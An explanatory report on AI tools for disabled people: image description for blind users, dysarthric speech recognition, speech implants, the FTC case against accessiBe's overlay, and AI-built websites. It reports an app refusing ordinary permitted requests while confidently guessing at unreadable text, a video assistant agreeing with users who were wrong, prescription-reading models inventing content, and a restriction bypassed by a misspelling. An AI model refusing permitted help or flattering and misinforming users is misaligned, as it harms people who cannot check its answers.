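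These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones probably read blurred labels better, but it is hard to infer how much better from the 2026 tests, which use other kinds of image. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set 85 puzzles that require repeated looking, such as counting connected shapes. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%. Few blind users need to count connected shapes, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that writes well also sees well.

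### Checking an answer without seeing

Research summarised in *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) found that blind users cannot check for themselves what an AI tells them about an image, and that some treat it as more reliable than it is. More than half of respondents to the product survey said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. In an older experiment that Garg and colleagues cite, blind people using a food recogniser noticed only half of its mistakes.

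Blind users can sometimes catch an AI's errors using ordinary knowledge. When Be My AI read the expiry date on a bag of salad as February 2024, the user knew the salad couldn't be that old. A wrong date two days away would have been much harder to catch.

Users can also retake the photo. In the Be My AI study, extra photos solved 66% of the cases where the first photo lacked the necessary information. But two-thirds of survey respondents who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. The apps often report that a photo is poor without explaining how to fix it, which is little use to someone who has been blind from birth and has never learned how framing or glare works.

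People can also check a description with a second tool. If two tools each make mistakes on 25% of flawed photos, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on only about 6% of them. But the same blur can cause errors in both, and in 2025 Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all used OpenAI models of the same generation. Agreement between tools is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, though disagreement is still a useful warning. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) builds on this idea by showing users how several models' descriptions of one image differ.

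Alharbi, Lor and colleagues studied how blind people verify and contest AI errors in *Misfitting With AI* (2024). Blind people's methods include using other senses and asking sighted people. They can tell a bottle from a box by touch and identify garlic powder by smell. A sighted volunteer is most useful when neither sense helps, such as when telling apart two tins of the same size.

### One error rate over a day

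Suppose a woman asks ten follow-up questions a day and 22.2% of the answers contain something false, as in the GPT-4o study:

false answers per day = 10 × 0.222 ≈ 2.2

chance of at least one = 1 − 0.778¹⁰ ≈ 0.92

If she notices half of them, she will believe about one false answer a day. A newer model would probably lower the figure, and it also depends on what she asks, since questions about text produce more errors than questions about colour. The cost of a false answer varies far more than its frequency:

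| Question | Possible cost of a false answer | How she might find out |
|---|---|---|
| Does this shirt match? | Embarrassment | A friend mentions it |
| How much is this bill? | Money, often recoverable | The next statement |
| Which medicine is this? | Serious illness | A pharmacist, or symptoms |
| Is it safe to cross? | Injury or death | Traffic noise, perhaps too late |

Even the best error rate in the product test, 1.5% with clear photos, is too high to rely on alone for medicines. At that rate, someone who identified a medicine twice a day would get about 11 wrong or incomplete answers a year. With flawed photos and GPT-4.1's error rate of 25%, they would get about 183. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 200 real Indian prescriptions. All four invented some content and scored 20 to 29 percentage points lower on the table of medicines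 than on the rest of the sheet. Handwritten prescriptions are harder to read than printed boxes, however. Some survey respondents use labels that a device reads by radio signal, which avoids the need for a photo.

AI's accuracy with money is less well measured, partly because the product test left out banknotes. If AI misreads a bill, the user at least has time to check with the bank.

A pedestrian on a road has no time to retake a photo, and under its terms Be My AI is "not designed or intended to be used as a mobility aid". In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) observed eight blind and low-vision people using ChatGPT's live video chat indoors and outdoors. It worked well on still scenes, and correctly told one man which of three chocolate bars had the most cocoa. When people were moving, they had to keep asking for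 updates. It also tended to agree with users, sometimes even when they were wrong, and asked some of them to check things by eye. Participants used it to supplement their usual mobility skills.

To be useful as a walking aid, an app would have to warn of hazards without being asked. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 hours of video, nearly all of it from blind people, and found that the models struggled most with unprompted warnings. The designer has to decide how likely a hazard must be before the app speaks, much as a benefits agency chooses a cut-off for its risk scores. Too low a threshold produces constant warnings that drown out the traffic the user is listening to, while too high a threshold means the app fails to mention hazards such as a step.

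### Describing people

Blind users often want to know about the people in a photo. One participant in a diary study asked whether two men at a party seemed to be a couple. Another objected when the app left out emotion, gender and eye colour, and wanted its best guess with a caveat. These users appeal to equality, since sighted people take in such details at a glance and a blind person who can't get them knows less than everyone else in the room.

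The main argument against letting software classify people in photos is that someone's appearance may not match their race or gender. A photo may show a wheelchair, but most disabilities are invisible. The person in the photo usually hasn't agreed to be classified, and they are the one who suffers if the guess is wrong.

Sighted people also guess wrongly, but they can see what their guess is based on and change their minds, while a blind user who hears "a woman" gets only the conclusion. An app could reduce this difference by describing visible features, such as a beard or a headscarf, and guessing at identity only on request. Its designer would still have to choose which features it mentions and when. If it mentions skin colour only when it is dark, for example, it treats white people as the default.

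Identifying people by their faces raises a separate problem, because an app that names strangers for a blind person can do the same for a stalker. Limiting it to friends who have agreed to be identified would meet much of the need. *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance* (2024) reports 14 Be My AI users' views on how appropriately the tool described people's identities, but interviews with users can't establish what the people in the photos want.

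In the diary study, the app was inconsistent about describing people's appearance. It refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour but described two other users' appearance to them. One man accidentally got around the restriction by misspelling his request.

### Refusals and warnings

The same app read one man's letter about his salary in full but refused to read another man's envelope. A sighted person doesn't need permission to read their own post. A rule meant to protect privacy can reduce it, because a blind person whose app refuses to read a letter may have to show it to a neighbour.

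Refusals are easier to defend when a mistake could cause injury. When some participants asked Be My AI for advice about medicines, it referred them to professionals, which Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues consider appropriate. Warnings alone seem to have a limited effect. Several tools warn against relying on them to read medicine labels, yet 45% of the survey respondents said they would mostly or almost always use only AI to do so. These respondents may not be careless, since late at night the alternative may be to take the tablet without any check or to miss a dose.

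Much of this dispute comes from apps refusing for the wrong reason. In the diary study, the app declined to answer questions on sensitive topics but gave confident answers when text was unreadable. Users would have been better served if it had answered the sensitive questions and declined to guess at unreadable text. One user suggested that the app should say "I can't be too sure" and then give its best reading.

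Warnings about possible errors only help blind users if the model can predict when it is likely to be wrong. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) tested how well models predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual question. In the main test, the models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds in 52% of pairs, close to chance, while the average results of other models identified it in 94%. Developers might therefore do better to base warnings on measured error rates, for example on curved labels or blurred photos, than on the model's stated confidence.

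Leaving an answer blank can also deprive the user of information. In the prescription test, the model that invented the least also attempted the fewest answers. All four models left more blanks on difficult but readable handwriting than on clear handwriting, so some of their apparent caution was a failure to report readable text.

### Privacy, cost and human help

Privacy can be a reason to choose AI or to avoid it. In the product survey, 56% would mostly use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, often because they would be embarrassed to discuss something with a stranger. When the concern was what happened to their data, 47% preferred a person. A volunteer might remember a bank balance they were shown, while an AI company might store the photo of it. Running an open model on one's own computer keeps the photos on that computer, but in the 2025 test this lowered accuracy on flawed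 photos from 75% to 44%. Newer open models have probably narrowed that gap.

Be My Eyes is free to blind users, and Double Tap's *Be My Eyes Surpasses 1 Million Users and Launches Foundation* reports that a new non-profit foundation aims to keep advanced AI tools free. Aira, which provides trained human interpreters, charged about $65 a month in 2025. Meta's glasses started at $299, and a rival pair designed with blind users was due to cost $599 plus a subscription, according to Space Daily.

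The price difference gives institutions a reason to replace people with software. A hospital might stop paying for trained interpreters because its patients have a free app. A care assessor might record that an app reads a man's letters and conclude that he no longer needs a person to do it. Australia's aged care algorithm already considers how well a person's existing help meets their needs, so a careless entry like this could lower his budget. These examples are hypothetical, but misread letters would be harder to measure than the savings.

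Blind people have mostly used AI in addition to human help. Half of the survey respondents still used sighted interpreters at least weekly to identify products. Most preferred a person when safety was most important, and 55% preferred one when looking for a particular item in a shop, where a person can guess which aisle to try.

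## AI that recognises and produces speech

Someone dictating a message can usually see the software's mistakes on the screen, but correcting them may mean repeating the words to the same software that got them wrong. Such mistakes are common for people with dysarthria, in which damage to the nervous system leaves the speech muscles weak, stiff or hard to coordinate. Its causes include Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease. Other AI systems help people who can barely speak or cannot speak at all by predicting what they are typing with their eyes or turning their brain signals into words.

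### Word error rate

Researchers usually score speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025), in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*, compare two systems' attempts at "how do you spell exercise":

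| Software's version | Mistakes | Word error rate | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| how do you feel exercise | "feel" for "spell" | 1 ÷ 5 = 20% | 42% |
| how to spell exercise | "to" for "do", "you" missing | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 90% |

The meaning score comes from a formula fitted to six readers' ratings of how well they could understand the speaker. The second version has twice as many errors but is far more useful. The meaning score and word error rate rank whole systems almost identically, so word error rate is a fair way to compare systems, though it doesn't reliably show how useful any one sentence is.

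The error rate can exceed 100% because it includes words the recogniser adds that the speaker didn't say. In tests reported in *EasyCall corpus* (2021), one recogniser's error rate averaged 27% for healthy speakers and 135% for speakers with dysarthria.

### Why ordinary recognisers fail

Speech recognition software learns to match sounds to words using recordings, mostly of people without speech impairments. If a speaker cannot pronounce "st", their "stop" may sound like "top". The software can then identify the sounds correctly and still write the wrong word.

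A speech recogniser trained on one kind of dysarthria does not work as well on others. Parkinson's disease tends to make speech quiet, flat and imprecise. Stiff muscles make it strained and irregular, weak muscles make it breathy and nasal, and poor coordination makes it slurred. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Singh, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's Whisper recogniser on people with Parkinson's. Its word error rate was 10.7% for new speakers with the same disease and 39.6% for eight people with cerebral palsy or ALS, though several of the eight also had severe impairments.

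*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services on recordings of the same eight people. The leading services got 1% to 2% of words wrong for people with mild dysarthria, but every service got more than 51% wrong for people with severe dysarthria. GPT-4o sometimes answered severely dysarthric speech in another language. Telling it to transcribe word for word reduced its error rate on this speech from 60% to 53%.

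Telling a model about a speaker's condition does little to help it recognise their speech. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, Moure, Pokel and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the speaker's diagnosis and a clinician's description of their speech. This made little difference to some models and made others worse. Even after further training, one model did equally well when given a different speaker's clinical profile. The models needed more recordings of dysarthric speech.

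### The Speech Accessibility Project

Until 2023, researchers had very few recordings of people with speech impairments that they could share. The largest English collection suitable for standard training and testing held 22 hours of speech from 16 people. Google had gathered over 1,000 hours through its Project Euphonia, but the participants had not agreed to let it share their recordings.

The University of Illinois set up the Speech Accessibility Project to fill this gap, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The project began in April 2023 with people who had Parkinson's, according to its *FAQ on using our data*. *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a speech therapist met each volunteer, assessed their speech and went through the consent form. The therapists turned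 away 463 of the first 746 people to register because their speech was within normal limits.

Participants recorded themselves at home, on their own equipment and when it suited them, with a helper if necessary. They read out commands as well as sentences from novels, and answered open questions. The therapists asked them to speak as they would to their family after a long day, because people often speak more clearly than usual to a computer.

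From November 2023 the project also recruited people with Down's syndrome, cerebral palsy, ALS or a past stroke. Many had never heard of the project or did not trust it, and some had had bad experiences with research. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) credits nearly 15 partner organisations with bringing in participants and helping design the recording process. The team changed the prompts and software for different groups. For example, it asked people with Parkinson's to explain how to change a tyre, but in a version with simpler language it asked how to send a text message. By August 2025 nearly 2,000 people had enrolled, and the project next planned to recruit people who stutter and people who are deaf or hard of hearing.

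The Speech Accessibility Project pays participants $180 in Amazon gift codes for 600 recordings, or 30 cents each, plus up to $90 for a caregiver who helps, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Participants agree that companies may use their speech to develop products, and anyone who uses the data must promise not to try to identify them. Participants can withdraw their recordings from future experiments, but a company can presumably keep a model it has already trained on them. State privacy laws prevented residents of Texas, Washington and Illinois, where the project is based, from taking part.

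The Speech Accessibility Project's data package now holds 1,090 hours of speech from about 1,130 people, according to *Conduct research through the project*. Disabled people made these recordings specifically for the project and influenced how it collected them, whereas Idaho based its care budgets on spending records that nobody had collected to measure need. The companies still decide what to build with the recordings.

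So far, the remedy has mainly reached English speakers. *CANDOR* (2026), a multilingual collection of dysarthric speech, takes 1,236 of its 2,057 dysarthric speakers from the project. It includes seven Portuguese speakers and 0.4 hours of their speech.

### What the recordings changed

In the project's first tests, a recogniser that got 3.4% of words wrong for typical speakers got 36.3% wrong for people with Parkinson's. Training on the project's recordings reduced that to 23.7%. In a competition that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2025, the winning team's system got 8.1% of words wrong for a later set of speakers, compared with 17.8% for the best system without such training.

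*Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) describes an entry in a second competition, which had fewer speakers with Parkinson's and more with other conditions. The system got 7.8% of characters wrong, about half the organisers' baseline of 15.3%. The versions for live use ran on ordinary processors and finished the text about half a second after the speaker stopped.

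Moure and colleagues trained a recogniser called Voxtral on the project's data and tested it on people it had not heard before. The improvement varied by condition:

| Condition | Speakers | Word error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down's syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Overall, the error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%. But of the 11,218 recordings in the test, clinicians had rated only 21 as severely impaired, and the trained model still got 62% of the words in those wrong. If it had transcribed all 21 perfectly, the average would have improved by

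21 ÷ 11,218 × 62 ≈ 0.12 percentage points

The average could therefore have halved without any improvement for people with the most severe impairments. A team competing to lower the average has almost no incentive to work on these people's speech.

Results are better in studies that test more people whose speech is hard to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues grouped 124 new speakers by how badly Whisper transcribed their speech. On sentences that were not in the training data, training removed 41% of the errors for the hardest group to transcribe and 20% for the easiest. For the hardest group, 31% of characters were still wrong.

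Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, found that errors fell by about a third at every level of severity when they added the Euphonia recordings to the training of a large Google recogniser. The recordings were about 1% of the training data in that stage, and accuracy for typical speakers did not suffer. The last two columns below convert their error rates into the chance that the software gets every word of a five-word command right, if each word is an independent trial:

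| Severity | Word error rate before | After | Whole command right before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10.7% | 7.3% | 57% | 68% |
| Moderate | 29.5% | 19.6% | 17% | 34% |
| Severe | 48.1% | 31.3% | 4% | 15% |

The error rate fell by the most percentage points for people with severe dysarthria, but they would still have to repeat about 85% of their commands. The number of usable commands rises most for people with moderate dysarthria.

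A speech recognition model trained on one person's voice can make fewer errors than a shared model. On recordings where the two could be compared, Tobin and colleagues' shared model had a word error rate of 17.5%, while personalised models reached 11.3% despite using an older and much smaller design. But making the recordings is hard for someone who tires quickly, and a personalised model goes out of date as ALS changes the speaker's voice. A short list of fixed commands may be a good compromise. When speakers repeated sentences they had already recorded for training, Nguyen and colleagues' system got under 1% of characters wrong, although the training and test recordings came from the same sessions.

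### Typing with the eyes

Some people cannot speak clearly enough for any recogniser and can move little except their eyes. They can type by looking at letters on a screen, or by pressing a switch when the computer highlights the letter they want. *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* reports that eye typing is usually slower than 10 words a minute, compared with up to 190 for speech. At 8 words a minute, "Can you open the window" takes almost 40 seconds.

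The same study introduced SpeakFaster, a Google system from 2024. The user types only the first letter of each word, here "cyotw", and a language model uses the conversation so far to suggest full sentences. Typing the letters and choosing a sentence takes six keystrokes instead of 23. If none of the suggestions is right, the user can spell out a word and the model suggests new sentences.

In computer simulations, SpeakFaster saved 57% more keystrokes than an ordinary predictive keyboard. The researchers then tested it with 19 people who did not need communication aids and typed by hand on a phone. These participants also saved keystrokes, but their speed changed little because reading suggestions takes time. Each keystroke is slow for people who type with their eyes, and two such users with ALS wrote 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual method. This is promising, but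 two people are too few to show how well it would work for others.

Later work has combined language models with other ways of typing. In *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities*, users blink to choose ever smaller groups of letters, and a language model corrects their spelling and spacing. Ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast with this method as with three others. The test covered messages about four needs, such as feeling hot or wanting to change position, so it provides little evidence of how well the method works for conversation.

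### Who wrote the sentence?

"Cyotw" could also stand for "Can you order the wine". The user decides which sentence to send, and every word has to start with a letter they chose, so most of the message is still theirs. They have much less say if a system offers complete replies based only on what the other person said.

Slow typists also lose more time when they reject a suggestion and type their own answer. Suppose a care assessor asks a woman about meals, and she wants to answer, "I can eat alone, but only when somebody cuts the food." At 8 words a minute, typing that takes her more than 80 seconds. If the software offers "I can eat alone" after five seconds, she may accept it and leave out the part of her answer that affects her home care hours.

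But if she types every word herself, the assessor may have moved on by the time she finishes, or her daughter may have answered for her. A faster system can give her more control over the conversation, even if she has less control over the wording. She could switch off full-sentence suggestions for medical appointments and assessments and leave them on for chatting with friends.

Researchers cannot use keystroke savings to decide how to make this trade-off, because a sentence a user accepts reluctantly saves as many keystrokes as one the user wanted. Researchers would have to ask users afterwards whether the message was what they meant, and compare the suggestions they accepted with what they wrote when they had plenty of time.

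### From electrodes to words

A speech implant records from the part of the brain that controls the muscles used in speech while a person tries to talk. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe one that a man with ALS uses at home. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023. It works in five steps:

1. Four small arrays with 64 electrodes each pick up the electrical activity of nearby brain cells.
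2. Software filters out noise and calculates two measures of activity for each electrode, giving 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
3. A neural network uses these numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, how likely it is that he is trying to make each of 39 English speech sounds, or none.
4. Language models find the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000.
5. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice modelled on his own from before the disease can read them out.

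The language models can correct a misread sound, but they can also replace an unusual word with a common one, so mistakes can read smoothly. If he tries to say "call Dan", the screen may show "call Dad". He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct. He can see and fix such an error, but a listener might not suspect one.

### The main trials

Two trials published in 2023 showed that implants could approach the speed of conversation. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, gives a median of 78 words a minute and a 25% word error rate for one of them, which also animated a face on a screen. The table covers the other 2023 trial and later results from related research:

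| Test | People | Vocabulary | Words a minute | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | 50 | 62 | 9.1% |
| Attempted speech, 2023 | 1 | 125,000 | 62 | 23.8% |
| Attempted speech, 2024 | 1 | 125,000 | About 32 | 2.5% |
| Inner speech, 2025 | 3 | 50 | – | 14–33% |
| Inner speech, 2025 | 2 | 125,000 | – | 26–54% |
| Attempted speech aloud, 2026 | 1 | 125,000 | 31 | Under 1% |
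| Silent attempted speech, 2026 | 1 | 125,000 | 50 | 3.5% |

The seven rows come from three people. The 2024 and 2026 results are from the man in Card and colleagues' study, who also took part in the inner speech tests.

His experience at home is the best evidence that an implant can be useful outside a laboratory. Over almost two years he used it for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, averaging 56 words a minute. He had managed 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people who had learned to understand his speech. He kept a full-time job and chose the implant over his other ways of communicating.

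The 2026 error rates in the table come from tests in which he copied sentences from a screen. At home, his sentences averaged about 11 words. If the silent-speech error rate of 3.5% had applied there, and errors were independent, about 68% of sentences (0.965¹¹) would have had no errors. He rated 53% as correct straight away, corrected another 13% himself, and rated 26% as mostly correct; the remaining 8% or so were wrong. The comparison is rough because the software improved during the study and he often ran several sentences together, but Card and colleagues also say accuracy was less consistent in free conversation.

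He still needs other people's help to use it. His carers spend about 20 minutes a day connecting wires to sockets on his skull and starting the computers. The equipment fills a wheeled rack, so he cannot take it out of the house.

### Decoding inner speech

Trying to move the mouth is tiring for many people with paralysis, and imagining the words would be easier. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports the first two sets of inner speech results in the table. With 50 possible words, the system got between one in seven and one in three words wrong. With the large vocabulary, one person's error rate was 54%, which is too high for conversation.

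Decoding inner speech raises a privacy problem even at these error rates, because a person may not want a computer to read out something they only thought. The researchers tried two safeguards. They trained the system for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For people who want to use inner speech, they kept the system locked until the user imagined the password "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised about 98% of the time. A rare phrase makes accidental unlocking unlikely, but once unlocked, the system still has to separate what the user wants to say from other thoughts.

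Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't put words in my mouth* that hearing other people speak can also falsely activate an implant. The man with ALS also has a privacy mode that stops the researchers from storing his data. This protects his conversations from later analysis, which is a different problem from keeping a thought off the screen.

### Company trials and long-term support

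No company had approval to sell a speech implant in the United States by late 2026. Paradromics announced in September that the first person with its fully implanted, wireless device had used it to choose her own words and talk to her grandchildren by phone. She is a Michigan woman with motor neurone disease who took part in an early feasibility study, which is too small to establish how well a device works in general. In October the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let Paradromics recruit nationwide through three medical centres. Until then, participants had to live within a four-hour drive of one.

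Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is further along with a device for controlling computers. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November the FDA allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. The company says more than 30 people have had its implant, but most of that experience is with moving a cursor or typing. In its separate speech trial, VOICE, the implant has turned one patient's imagined speech into audible words in a copy of their old voice. Myle notes in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data is still to come.

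People who get these implants will need support for as long as they use them. After the retinal implant company Second Sight ran into financial trouble in 2020, some blind people with its implants could no longer get repairs or upgrades. A speech implant may need even more upkeep. Card and colleagues' system runs on four linked computers, and its software keeps retraining itself because brain signals drift. If a company closes or a trial loses its funding, a person could be left unable to communicate faster than a few words a minute, even if the electrodes still work. Before surgery, a participant needs to know who will pay for repairs and software after the trial, and whether another team could take over the system if the first one stops.

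## Automated website repair and the accessiBe case

Assistive technology often fails because of how a website is built. A blind person's screen reader works from a page's code, so it can only read out what the code describes. People who can't use a mouse move through a page with the Tab key or a switch, so every link, box and button has to work with those controls.

If an online shop marks its basket with a picture of a trolley and the developer didn't name that button in the code, a blind customer using a screen reader hears only "button". If a photo has no written description, known as alt text, she may hear something like "img_4534". A third common fault is the keyboard trap, in which someone can tab into the calendar on a booking form but can't tab out, so they can't submit the form. A sighted developer using a mouse will probably notice none of these faults.

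The usual standard for website accessibility is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium, an international standards body. WCAG consists of testable rules called success criteria, at three levels. Level A covers the basics, and most laws and policies use the stricter level AA. To reach AA, a site has to meet every relevant criterion at levels A and AA, so one unlabelled button is enough to fail.

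### What an overlay does

An overlay is a script that a site's owner adds to its pages, often by pasting in one line of code. When someone opens a page, the script runs in their browser and changes the page for that visit, but the site's code stays the same. Most overlays add a toolbar for enlarging text or changing colours. Some also use AI to look for faults and repair them. To name the trolley button, for example, the software must guess its purpose from the picture and the surrounding code.

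The main attraction of automated repair is its price. accessiBe, a company founded in Israel in 2018, charged $490 a year to use its overlay, accessWidget, on a site with fewer than 1,000 pages. The company advertised that the toolbar met 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, that AI dealt with the other 70% within 48 hours, and that a new scan every 24 hours kept the site compliant. A small shop with no developer had good reason to find this appealing.

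### The case against accessiBe

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that these claims were false, misleading or unsupported. The FTC's *Complaint* lists faults that people found by testing sites with accessWidget by hand:

| On the screen | What a blind visitor heard |
|---|---|
| A photo of steak | "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" |
| A down payment of 20% in a mortgage calculator | "Text" |
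| A five-star rating | A "previous" button |
| An item going into the shopping cart | Nothing |

On one reservation form, keyboard users could not move from one month to the next. The overlay also didn't repair PDF files, videos, or pages on another company's domain, such as an outside booking service. According to the FTC, accessiBe disclosed such limits in its terms of service and other places where few buyers would look.

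The complaint says that faults occurred "in a number of instances" but doesn't say how many sites the testers checked, so it gives no failure rate. There is stronger evidence in its account of accessiBe's own testing, in which staff manually checked sites that used accessWidget and found errors on nearly all of them. The overlay may still have improved many of those sites, but accessiBe had promised full compliance.

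The FTC also objected to how the company had promoted the product. accessiBe paid $1,900 for a favourable review on Webdesigner Depot, which it approved before publication, and $850 for one on another site. The company or people working for it sometimes asked publishers not to label reviews as sponsored. accessiBe also hired a marketing firm to produce similar reviews and push criticism further down Google's search results.

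The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of 21 April 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million, which the agency may use for refunds. The company may not claim that its automated products can make or keep any website compliant unless it has reliable evidence from qualified people using accepted methods. It must disclose its ties to reviewers and tell customers before they pay that the product won't repair pages on other domains unless those domains also use it. The order lasts 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

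The $1 million payment was small, about $6 for each of the 167,743 businesses that accessiBe's home page had said trusted it. The order regulates what accessiBe tells its customers, not how well the overlay works, so the company can keep selling the same product if it describes it honestly. The order gives nothing to blind people who couldn't use those customers' websites.

accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement* stresses that the company admitted no wrongdoing. It calls the allegations largely outdated, since they concern 2019 to 2022, and says the testing was flawed. accessiBe also says that it checked the claims with outside experts and could not reproduce many of the errors. That isn't strong evidence either way, because websites change constantly and a fault from 2021 may have disappeared for other reasons. Nor does it explain the errors that the company's own testers found.

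The company is right that the FTC did not challenge its ability to make sites comply with the ADA. The complaint dealt only with WCAG. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to say whether the ADA or WCAG makes a business responsible for other companies' pages that its site relies on.

### What blind users say

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2024). Of the 34 who had used an overlay's features, three called them very effective, seven somewhat effective, eight not very effective and 16 not at all effective. Twenty of the 47 had stopped visiting some sites, or visited them less, because of overlays.

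About half reported that an overlay's built-in screen reader clashed with their own. Both might speak at once, or the overlay might take over the keys that control the user's screen reader. CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), a summary from a University of Washington research centre, mentions overlays that blocked people from sites they had to use, such as those of utility companies.

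The survey can't separate the faults overlays caused from those they failed to repair. Although 62% of respondents reported missing or wrong labels on sites with overlays, many of those faults were probably there already. The researchers recruited through disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, and their interviewees knew a lot about technology. Some participants benefited from larger text or better contrast. People with dyslexia or limited hand movement might rate overlays differently, but the study didn't include them.

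One participant said of the companies that sell overlays, "We're not the customer." These companies sell to businesses that want to avoid lawsuits and may never learn that the overlay has driven blind visitors away.

### Lawsuits and private websites

Overlays don't reliably prevent lawsuits either. The law firm Fredrikson says plaintiffs have sued scores of companies that used accessiBe. This doesn't prove that the overlay attracted the lawsuits, since businesses that already fear being sued are more likely to buy one. But when the eyewear retailer Eyebobs settled such a case, it had to carry out an audit, set up an accessibility team and train its staff (Roselli, 2021, *Overlays Underwhelm*), which is work the overlay was supposed to make unnecessary.

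The ADA doesn't mention websites. Title III, the part that covers private businesses, applies to "public accommodations" such as shops and restaurants, and federal appeals courts disagree about whether these must have physical premises. The First Circuit held in *Carparts* (1994) that they don't. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a blind man sue over a website and app he couldn't use to order pizza, because they connected customers to the company's restaurants. On that reasoning, a shop that exists only online may not be covered.

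The court in *Robles* also held that Domino's could be liable even though the government had never set a technical standard for private websites. Businesses therefore have to make their websites accessible without an official list of what to fix, which makes products that promise compliance easier to sell. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026) suggests that the Justice Department's rule for state and local governments could influence a future rule for businesses.

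### What automated tools can find and repair

An ordinary accessibility checker applies fixed rules. It can calculate the contrast between text and its background and detect whether a photo has a description, but not that a description of bread is wrong for a photo of steak. For this reason, the experts cited in the FTC's complaint say that people also have to test a site by hand.

Language models can judge meaning, so they may find some of what the checkers miss. Oyelayo, Abushaqra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair*, tested the model Kimi K2.5 on 331 faulty pages and their corrected versions. They scored it from 0 to 1, combining the share of faults it found with the share of its reports that were right. It scored 0.83 on faults of meaning, such as misleading labels, but only 0.48 on layout faults, such as poor contrast. Its overall score of about 0.65 was close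 to that of a rule-based checker. Using both would make sense, since a simple program can calculate contrast exactly.

Repair was harder. The model improved 80% of the pages and reduced the average number of faults from about 4 to 1.7, but it fully repaired fewer than 26%. About 30% of its repairs also changed the structure of the page, which could break something else. Letting the model work in repeated rounds raised the cost by 52% without improving the results.

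Other tests have gone better. The review *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes a study in which two older models corrected their own work on banking homepages until experts rated the remaining problems at zero severity. In another study it covers, an older ChatGPT model fixed just under half the faults on participants' websites. Results seem to depend heavily on the pages, the instructions and who checks the work.

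### Websites written by AI

Building accessible pages in the first place would be better, and AI now writes many new pages. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites, 30 each of a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The plain-English requests described features but didn't ask for accessibility. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

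Of the agents' 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but none was fully accessible. The sites averaged 80 faulty elements each, and all had text with too little contrast. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, some form fields had no reliable label. The agents mentioned accessibility in about half of the runs whose reasoning the researchers could read, but never ran an accessibility check.

Huq and colleagues scored each site with a formula:

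score = 100 × (1 − (share of elements with a fault + share of criteria broken) ÷ 2)

The average was 88, which sounds better than it is. Suppose a form has 200 elements and one fault, a "submit" button that doesn't respond to the keyboard, and the checkers cover 40 criteria. The score is

100 × (1 − (0.005 + 0.025) ÷ 2) = 98.5

and a keyboard user still can't send the form. Three blind testers tried one site of each kind, and the number of faults the software had counted was a poor guide to their experience. The travel journal had 25 faulty elements but gave each tester only two or three problems, while the meal planner had 15 and gave them between five and ten.

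The researchers then built 24 of the sites again with each of two "Skills", files of instructions that an agent can consult as it works:

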